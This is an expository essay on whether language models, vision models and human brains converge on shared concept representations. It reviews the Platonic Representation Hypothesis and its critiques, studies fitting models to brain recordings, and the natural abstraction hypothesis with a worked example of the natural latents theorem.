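GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions closest to vision, and Gemini's improvement on PaLM followed a similar but weaker pattern. This suggests that images help, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways. Gemini still didn't reach the human level on any sensory dimension.

A model can lack sensory features and still have much of a concept. People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, mostly by inference, and they still have the concept of a flower. But a system that has never handled anything may make mistakes that a blind person wouldn't, since blind people have touch, smell and movement.

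The study measured ratings that the models gave when asked. The prompt for excitement asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could answer well by knowing about people, without responding to the word as they do.

### Did the models inherit the categories?

All these comparisons have the same confound. The models learned from text by people who had already sorted the world into fruit, furniture and vehicles. A model that reproduces those categories may have picked them up from the way people write. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that models arrange concepts much as knowledge bases such as Wikidata do. People compile those knowledge bases, so we'd expect this result if the models had inherited the arrangement.

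In some experiments, even the prompt contains human categories. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT definitions that described the alpaca as a domesticated llama, the antelope as a ruminant and the armour as a protective covering made of metal. These definitions nearly supply the answer. Gemini saw photographs without such definitions, but it had also learned from human text.

Several results fit the inheritance explanation. In Shani and colleagues' comparison, Word2Vec and GloVe, older word vectors that reflect little more than which words occur together, matched human categories about as well as modern language models did. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, a network that learns from images without labels or captions, developed hardly any dimensions of meaning, though SimCLR is fairly small and old, and a better network might develop more without text. The language models' maps are also weakest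 on colour and texture, which people seldom describe in writing because readers can take them for granted.

More recent models show a similar unevenness. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. This may be because people have named objects and written a great deal about them, while an unfamiliar shape has no name to learn. The way these systems process images could also explain the difference, so the result is only suggestive.

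Whether it matters that a model inherited its categories from human text depends on the claim being made. Children also learn many of their categories from what people say, and we don't call those categories fake. A developer who wants to find the concept of a vehicle inside a network doesn't need to know how it got there. But inherited agreement is very poor evidence that an AI system would arrive at human concepts independently. It also gives less assurance that the system will sort things as people do in cases people haven't written about, where it has no human sorting to copy. Better brain data can't remove this confound, because the people being scanned share the categories in the text.

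### From objects to abstract concepts

Most of this evidence concerns things like dogs, chairs and oranges, which may be the easiest case because their features tend to occur together. An animal with feathers usually also has a beak and lays eggs, so almost any sensible way of sorting animals will put the birds together.

Abstract concepts often lack such bundles. A threat is like a promise in that the speaker commits to a future action, but the listener doesn't want that action. Whether a threat belongs with a promise or with an insult depends on the purpose of the sorting. A learner could do very well on the 1,854 objects and still sort abstract concepts differently from people.

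Abstract words aren't a general weakness of language models, however. Xu, Peng and colleagues found no clear sign that models agreed less with people on abstract words than on concrete ones. GPT-3.5's average ratings of how good or bad a thing is had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that models could also infer abstract words from their descriptions, though that only tests whether a model finds the right word. They left a fuller study of abstract concepts to future work.

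Asking a model to rate or name the word "promise" doesn't test whether it recognises a promise made without using that word. Moral judgements about particular cases need separate tests, and people often disagree about those cases. If one person thinks breaking a promise was unforgivable and another thinks it was kind, their average rating may describe a view that neither holds.

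## Are AI models and human brains converging on one representation?

The categories in a language model may look human because people wrote the text it learned from. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation. They argue that networks that learn enough about the world will come to represent it in the same way, whatever kind of data they learn from, because there is only one world to learn about. If that is right, and the brain learns about the same world, a model and a brain could resemble each other without either copying the other, and the resemblance should grow as models improve.

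### Three pressures towards convergence

The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the reality that produced them. Huh and colleagues call the endpoint a shared statistical model of reality, a record of which events happen and which tend to happen together. They propose that three pressures push networks towards it.

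One pressure toward convergence is the number of tasks a network has to perform. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can do so by detecting wheels. If it also has to count the cats, describe them and predict where they will jump, far fewer representations will work. Next-token prediction amounts to many tasks, because different sentences require grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of cats.

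Greater capacity is another reason networks might converge. If there is a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to learn the best one, and those that do would have the same representation.

Finally, training tends to find simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger as networks grow.

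These arguments make convergence plausible but have gaps. Extra tasks reduce the number of workable representations, but not necessarily to one, and the capacity argument holds only if a single best representation exists. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks drew the same picture with very different internal organisation, which shows that ordinary training doesn't always find the tidy solution. However, those networks had only one picture to learn. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well. A system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

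### A proof for an idealised world

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen under certain assumptions. The proof is about contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the best such network satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

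Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of numbers for observation $x$. The left side measures how similar two lists are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together, and $c$ is a constant.

The logarithm compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. If a leash appears in 1% of all photographs but in 20% of those with a dog, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is 3.0. For two unrelated things the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The network's similarities therefore reflect which things tend to occur together.

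Huh and colleagues assume that the world consists of separate events, and that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence that no other event shares. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so a network that learns from pictures and a network that learns from sentences end up with identical similarities between events.

The theory relies heavily on this assumption, but pictures and sentences don't match one to one. "A dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, and each of those photographs has many good captions. If every event had only one picture and one sentence, a photo collection and a library would be the same data in two codes, and it would hardly be surprising if networks learned the same thing from both. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, giving the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to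 write and very hard to photograph. They suggest that two networks can agree only up to the information that their data share. A promise is also hard to photograph, since a photo of two people talking could show a promise, a threat or a chat about football. The theory is therefore weakest for abstract concepts, which matter most for any argument about values.

The proof also leaves out next-token prediction, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained to predict learn similar co-occurrence statistics. When they tested the idea on colours, similarities computed from which colours occur together in images and similarities taken from language models both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. This need not conflict with the finding that language models neglect colour when they compare objects, because a model can learn from text that orange is close to red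 without learning how red a fox is.

Other researchers object that the endpoint is unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained networks develop similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. The formula above does specify a target, but Huh and colleagues offer it as only one candidate.

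### Why brain fit can't settle the matter

Huh and colleagues cite the match between networks and brains as part of their evidence for convergence. They suggest the match may arise because brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds. They also cite Antonello and Huth's proposal that how well a representation fits the brain is better explained by how general it is than by the particular task the network was trained on.

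This creates a risk of circular reasoning. Language models may predict brain activity because both are converging on reality. But if those predictions are part of the evidence for convergence, the hypothesis can't independently confirm what the match between models and brains means. It needs other evidence, and most of its evidence does come from comparing networks with one another.

### Measuring neighbour overlap

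Huh and colleagues compared networks mainly by neighbour overlap, the share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Suppose a vision model processes photographs of five items and a language model processes their captions. With $k = 2$, an item's neighbours in each model are the two other items whose representations are closest to its own.

| Item | Vision model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Overlap |
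|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 1/2 |
| Wolf | beagle, cat | forest, beagle | 1/2 |
| Cat | beagle, wolf | beagle, sofa | 1/2 |
| Sofa | cat, beagle | cat, beagle | 1 |
| Forest | wolf, beagle | wolf, beagle | 1 |

In this invented example, the vision model puts the beagle next to the wolf because they look alike, while the language model puts it next to the sofa because people write about pets at home. The average overlap is 0.70. In general, for $n$ items,

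$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}, \qquad s_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

where $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours that model $A$ gives item $i$. Chance in the example is 2/4, or 0.50, so 0.70 is less impressive than it looks.

Neighbour overlap tests whether two systems arrange the same items in a similar way, which an encoding model doesn't test. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of visual tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, using each item's 10 nearest neighbours ($k = 10$). The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

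The overlap reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

### What calibration removes

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

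The first is width, the number of values a layer uses for each item. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities among the items at once. When the layers have many values and there are few items, even unrelated networks get a positive score on these measures. In the Wikipedia comparison, the widest layers had eight times as many values as there were items.

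Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances to find a good match, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and then searched for the best-matching layers again. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can get by luck. They took the threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score $s$:

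$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA scores and how capable the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

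Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on which items are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original hypothesis without refuting it. But it is considerably weaker than the original, because two networks with the same statistical model of reality, in the sense of Huh and colleagues' proof, would also agree on the distances between items.

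### Larger collections of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so an item can count as a near neighbour without being very similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this makes it too easy for networks to agree. If a collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both pair them. With thousands of cars, the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make, so the two disagree even though both choices are reasonable.

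To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection of possible neighbours. With $k = 10$, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 queries. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just an artefact of the measure.

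When $k$ was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. The original trend, in which better language models match vision models more closely, fits this conclusion. In a collection of a million, the trend disappeared at $k = 10$ but remained when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

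Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued with newer language models. It partly did when they measured a model's ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, the newer models no longer followed the older models' trend, and their match with vision models levelled off. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might raise this limit.

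Missing information in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Longer captions improved the match, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Under representational similarity analysis, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement among vision models.

One result from Koepke and colleagues fits the "broad categories only" reading less well. When they compared images within a single category, such as different pictures of the same kind of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the average positions of whole categories, the figure was 84% (0.79 between vision and language models, against 0.94 between the least similar vision models). By this measure, the models agreed on details about as well as they agreed on categories.

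### Shared relations without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a measure of nearby relations (neighbour overlap) with measures of overall distances (such as CKA). These measures differ both in the range of relations they cover and in whether they require distances to match, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains why convergence fails. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors.

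To compare the whole collection without relying on exact distances, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length. They counted how many links two models' trees had in common. Tree overlap rose with model capability in much the same way as neighbour overlap, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 model pairs.

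You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link earned a credit of

$$w = e^{-|\log D_A - \log D_B|/\tau}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two models, scaled to be comparable, and $\tau$ (not the calibration threshold here) sets how strict the test is. The table shows how much credit two items would get if one model placed them 10% further apart than the other, and how much of the original overlap remained.

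| $\tau$ | Credit for a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

When the score falls to about 5%, the test is giving almost no credit for a 10% mismatch. The three rows are roughly what we would expect if the distances for shared pairs typically differed by 10% to 20%, which isn't a huge disagreement. You and colleagues point out that the scores have to fall as the test gets stricter. They put more weight on the fact that the advantage of more capable models also faded. If networks were converging on the same distances, the more capable ones should have kept that advantage.

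### Do the four studies contradict each other?

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the conflict comes from tests of different strength. If two models agree on every distance between items, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's nearest neighbours. But models can share neighbours and disagree about everything else. Huh and colleagues describe idealised learners that agree on all the distances, which is one of the strongest tests, but the evidence they present comes from neighbour overlap, which is one of the weaker ones.

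Shi and colleagues also tested the three critiques. They found that the drop in CKA can come from the way Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best match over all layers. The CKA score that can arise by chance depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, so the correction can grow faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead picked a middle or final layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

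That conclusion is appropriately modest, because two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depended on how the researchers scaled the activations. Switching from Huh and colleagues' method to a common alternative changed the trend in another family, BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Since a routine choice like this can reverse even the neighbour trend, it is hard to treat the trend as a basic fact about how networks develop.

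Shi and colleagues reply to Koepke and colleagues that a larger collection tests finer detail. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions, so part of the fall in overlap comes from the change of scale. This is clearly right, but their own measurements also support the critique. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, median overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. At the typical rates they report, pairs of vision models would lose a little under 60% of their overlap over the same range, and copies of one language model trained from different random starting points would lose about 4%. The scale changed equally for all of them, so vision and language models do disagree more about fine detail than the other pairs do.

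The minimum spanning trees used by You and colleagues always link each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with $k = 1$ and adds little evidence of agreement across the whole collection.

They also checked whether the distances mismatched only because one model stretches the long ones, while both models rank all the distances identically. In the typical pair, allowing for such stretching explained at most a further 0.12% of the disagreement, beyond what a simple change of scale explained. The models seem to differ in which things they represent as more alike, and not just in how they scale the differences.

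There is decent evidence that vision and language models arrange the things in ordinary captioned images in broadly the same way. The evidence that all capable networks are approaching a single representation is much weaker. A model could place "promise" near "oath" and "contract", as people do, and still differ from them on whether a vague assurance is closer to a promise or to a forecast. Photo captions hardly test that kind of distinction.

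### Adding the brain

The comparisons so far involve only networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of 25 brain studies, extends the hypothesis to brains and proposes a test. If factors such as scale push networks towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then the same factors should also make networks match the brain better.

Results on this test partly support the hypothesis. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, report that larger models match the brain better, which agrees with the findings of Li and colleagues and of *Alignment between Brains and AI*. But Ryskina and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match to the brain levelled off as networks kept getting better at prediction, and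 Caucheteux and King found that it fell.

Gröger and colleagues note that network width can also inflate brain-fit scores, because a larger network gives the regression more features. Studies therefore need to control for the number of features before treating a link between network size and brain fit as evidence of convergence.

A more direct approach is to look at where models agree and disagree. If models match the brain because they have all found the same representation, they should match it best on sentences they represent alike. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with seven language models in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They selected one set of sentences that the models represented very similarly and another on which the models agreed little, then used fMRI to record people's responses to both. None of the models predicted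 the responses to the second set well.

This is informative because one of the seven models, if its design were especially brain-like, could have predicted brain responses to the low-agreement sentences where the others failed. None did, so what the models have in common appears to account for most of their fit to the brain. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that high-performing networks and brains have converged on the same representations.

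The result could have other explanations. Low-agreement sentences may be unusual or ambiguous, which might also make people's brain responses less consistent and harder for any model to predict. High-agreement sentences may differ from each other in obvious ways, such as topic, that every model and brain captures. Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, the convergence is incomplete, because people understand some ordinary sentences on which the models match neither each other nor the brain.

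### A few shared dimensions in vision

A session at CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, brought together proponents and critics of universal representations. The organisers asked whether features that networks don't share with each other are necessarily unlike the brain's. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) had already found that, in vision, such features are mostly unlike the brain's.

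They broke each layer's activity into independent dimensions, over 200,000 in all. For each dimension $d$, they computed how well other networks could predict it:

$$\text{universality}_d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{d,j}$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is how accurately a regression on network $j$'s activity predicts dimension $d$ for images not used to fit it. A score near 1 means that all the networks have the dimension in some form. Chen and Bonner then computed the same kind of average, replacing the other networks with fMRI recordings from eight people who had each viewed 872 photographs. Because this regression predicts the network's dimensions from brain activity, it can reveal features of the network that the brain lacks.

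The researchers compared three sets of trained networks. The first had 20 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights, the second had 19 networks with different architectures, and the third had nine networks trained on different tasks, from naming objects to solving image jigsaw puzzles. All three sets gave nearly the same result. Most dimensions were specific to one network, and brain activity couldn't predict them. A few were common to all the networks, and brain activity predicted those well. Almost no dimensions were both rare among the networks and well predicted by brain activity.

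Untrained networks also shared dimensions because they processed the same images, but these dimensions matched the brain much less. The shared dimensions in trained networks therefore reflect learning. Even in late layers, these dimensions grouped images into animals, food and sports, so they captured more than edges and colours. When Chen and Bonner reduced a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its representational similarity to the brain hardly changed.

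A LessWrong reader, in the quick take *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It shows that networks with quite different designs converge, but only narrowly. If fewer than ten dimensions can produce nearly all of a network's similarity to the brain, that similarity is almost no evidence about the network's other dimensions. This may be why all nine vision networks that Storrs and colleagues tested fit the brain well. It also makes the partial overlap that worries some safety researchers look realistic.

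The contrast may look larger than it is because fMRI is coarse. It registers broad distinctions, such as animals versus food, better than fine ones, so some dimensions that look peculiar to one network may have counterparts in the brain that the scanner can't detect. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern after adjusting for how reliable the recordings were, but that adjustment can't recover detail the scanner never recorded.

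### One reality or one internet?

The main alternative to the Platonic explanation is that the networks learned from the same human-made data. People choose what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the frame, and write captions about the parts they find interesting. A vision model and a language model trained on internet data may agree because people made both datasets. Koepke and colleagues say that the broad agreement they found is "expected from overlapping internet data".

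Huh and colleagues' three pressures fit this explanation equally well. More tasks, greater capacity and a preference for simplicity would push networks towards whatever structure their data share. If the data come from people, that could be the structure of human interests, and the trend with model size would look the same. Huh and colleagues argue that enough data, such as the entire internet and all scientific measurements, would determine the structure of reality. But the photographs on the internet reflect what people choose to photograph, so they show far more weddings than deep-sea vents.

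They also mention a social cause. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and they keep the designs that succeed. This could make networks resemble people even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The brain evidence doesn't separate these explanations either. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found that language models trained on different languages developed similar representations, especially in their middle layers. Encoding models fitted to fMRI recordings of people hearing a story in English, Chinese or French could also predict brain activity in people who heard the same story in another of these languages. Sounds and spelling can't easily explain this, so the models and the listeners probably share something about meaning. But speakers of all three languages have similar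 bodies, have families and jobs, and write about many of the same things. We'd therefore expect this result whether meaning comes from reality or from a common human way of life.

Chen and Bonner's networks give the Platonic side somewhat better support. Several learned without human labels, from tasks such as working out how far an image had been rotated, and still developed the shared dimensions. The dimensions therefore probably don't come from the names people give things. But the photographs, which people took, could still have influenced them.

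A fairer test would be to train networks on images that nobody selected, such as footage from cameras that take pictures at random times and places, and compare them with networks trained on internet data and with human brains. If the shared dimensions still appeared, reality would explain them better than human selection, and the reverse would be true if they weakened or changed. The answer matters for future AI systems that learn mostly from simulations or their own actions, because any likeness to the brain that depends on human-made data could fade in those systems.

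Even convincing evidence of convergence would not settle what the shared patterns represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this problem, called the disjunction problem, from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a pattern in a network becomes active for promises and also for confident forecasts such as "I promise you it's going to rain". The pattern might represent promises and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent a broader category, promises or confident forecasts, and make none. Measures of similarity can't distinguish these cases, because a second network with the same pattern would match the first equally well in both. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve. In this example, researchers could check whether the network goes on to treat the forecaster as having broken their word when the day turns out dry.

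## Does the natural abstraction hypothesis explain shared concepts?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about whole representations, while the natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why very different learners might end up with the same individual concepts. If it is right, a brain and a language model could both have the concept of a dog because of what dogs are like, not only because people have written so much about them.

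John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher, developed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the fact that most details make no difference at a distance. A gear contains vast numbers of vibrating atoms, but predicting what the rest of the machine will do only requires knowing how the gear is turning. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of the information about one part of the world that is still relevant "far away".

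The hypothesis combines three claims:

- The world has compact summaries of this kind.
- A wide range of learners find and use roughly the same ones.
- Most human concepts are such summaries.

The success of science supports the first claim. About a dozen measurements are enough to predict how fast a sled will slide down a hill, although billions of other facts about the sled and the hill might have mattered.

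The second claim matters most for AI and has the least direct evidence. More than one summary can be useful, so different learners could settle on different ones. Wentworth expects the good summaries to be roughly discrete, with gaps between them. For example, a learner may track a gear's speed or its temperature, but has no reason to track the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. Learners can also have different subsets of the natural concepts. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but would learn it quickly if they saw some.

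The third claim is more plausible for trees than for justice, because the human idea of justice may depend on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently.

An informal essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, argues for the hypothesis from the way people learn words. There are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", yet people usually understand the word after someone points out one to five dogs. They must already have had a short list of candidate meanings, much the same as the speaker's. This is good evidence that people share candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about networks, because people may share those concepts as a result of having similar brains.

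### When one learner's concept translates into another's

An AI system meant to learn human values needs a reliable way to map between its internal variables and people's, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a mapping must exist. Two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, give the same predictions:

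$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

But each learner explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, may be quite different. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$.

**Mediation** means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Once a learner knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part tells them nothing more about the other:

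$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

**Redundancy** means that either part is enough to reveal $\Lambda$, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because you can measure it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and two well-separated regions share no other information.

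The theorem assumes that both learners' latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, no matter which mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Bob knows the value of his latent but Alice's could still have either of two values. He could find out which from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. Seeing $X_1$ would therefore give him new information about $X_2$, which contradicts mediation. So Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

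Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, which mediates because someone who knows $X_1$ has nothing more to learn from it. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent would have to be a function of $X_2$ as well.

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. Write $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains on average after seeing $X$. The theorem then becomes a bound:

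$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2)$$

The first term on the right measures how much information the two parts still give about each other once Bob's latent is known, and is zero if mediation is exact. The other two terms measure how much uncertainty about Alice's latent remains when only one of the parts is known. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation.

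### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Somebody flips the coin 200 times. $X_1$ is the first 100 flips, $X_2$ is the last 100, and Alice's latent is the bias.

Mediation holds exactly, because someone who already knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Someone who doesn't know the bias would take 68 heads in the first batch as a strong sign that the second will have about 70.

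Redundancy holds approximately. The best guess from one batch is 0.7 if there are more than 50 heads and 0.3 if there are fewer, with a random choice at exactly 50. If the true bias is 0.3, the probability of guessing wrong is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{100}\binom{100}{k}0.3^k\,0.7^{100-k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{100}{50}0.3^{50}\,0.7^{50} \approx 0.000016$$

This is about one batch in 64,000, and the answer is the same for a bias of 0.7. Shorter batches do much worse.

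| Flips per batch | Chance of misidentifying the bias | Uncertainty after one batch | Bound on translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.88 bits | 1.76 bits |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016% | 0.00006 bits | 0.00013 bits |

A natural latent may not exist if each part reveals too little. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows this with three single flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The bound in that example is 1.76 bits, which guarantees nothing because there is only one bit of uncertainty about the bias to begin with.

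Now suppose Bob thinks about which of four machines made the coin. Two make coins with a bias of 0.3 and two make coins with a bias of 0.7. His latent also mediates, and he can work out the bias from the machine. But Alice can't work out the machine from the bias, so the theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. Translation works both ways if both latents are natural.

Alice could also add a detail to her latent, such as whether the first flip came up heads. The new latent still mediates, but it fails redundancy because only the first batch shows that flip. Someone who has seen only the second batch can work out the bias and guess the likelier side, but the guess will be wrong 30% of the time. Bob's machine doesn't show the first flip either, so this detail doesn't translate.

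In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the coin can have any bias from 0 to 1, and the latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Even with 1,000 flips per batch, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this latent, over 900 times as much as in the example above. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5, which could easily give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the next. The easier example has no such coins. Everyday objects are more like the easier example, since hardly anything is halfway between a bird and a chair. Promises are more like Wentworth and Lorell's example, because many statements fall between a vague assurance and a firm promise.

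### Do brains and language models meet the conditions?

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the same observations. A person and a language model don't receive the same observations, since the person hears a bark while the model receives the word "barked". The theorem requires agreement only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so a defender of the hypothesis can restrict the comparison to text. But people and models don't predict text equally well. Even GPT-2 beat the average person in Goldstein and colleagues' guessing experiment, and later models predict better. Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the predictions agree exactly.

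The disagreement may not matter for every concept. If a model's advantage comes mostly from memorizing stock phrases, the model could still closely match a reader on how a promise in chapter one affects chapter nine. Researchers would have to check each concept separately.

Mediation is a bigger problem. When a transformer predicts a word in the second half of a story, its attention heads can draw on the activations for every earlier word. It doesn't compress the first half into one compact variable, so only the full set of those activations is certain to mediate between the halves, and that set is nearly a copy of the first half. With that set as the mediator, the theorem guarantees little more than that a natural latent is a function of the text, which redundancy already implies. Brain recordings, by contrast, capture so little of the brain's activity that nobody can show that the recorded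 part mediates anything.

Redundancy is also hard to establish for a concept like promising. Suppose Ana says on Monday that she will water her neighbour's plants, and she waters them on Saturday. Her watering them doesn't show that she had promised, because she might have done it just to be kind. A single case, like a single flip of the coin, provides little evidence.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* deals with the same problem for dogs by using large groups. One dog may have three legs, but any 1,000 random dogs give a good estimate of what dogs are generally like. Those general properties are an approximate natural latent. Similarly, any 1,000 random promises would show that people usually keep their word and complain when others don't.

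But somebody first has to separate the promises from the forecasts and threats, and the original question was whether a network does this the way people do. The essay acknowledges that the definition looks circular and proposes clustering to solve this. But clustering depends on which similarities count, and language models and people weight some similarities differently.

### Translating a concept is different from using it

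Even when its conditions hold, the theorem establishes only shared information. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but Bob may not group things as Alice does or draw the same conclusions. The result is in one respect weaker than a good brain fit, because an encoding model normally has to read the information out with a linear regression, while the function in the theorem can be arbitrarily complicated.

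Wentworth and Lorell say that whether many minds will converge on the same concepts "wasn't the main focus" of their paper, but they offer two intuitive reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that can carry only limited information from its observations to its predictions should tend to keep that variable. The latent also contains everything that can be recovered from each part separately, which makes it useful to a system with missing or unreliable inputs.

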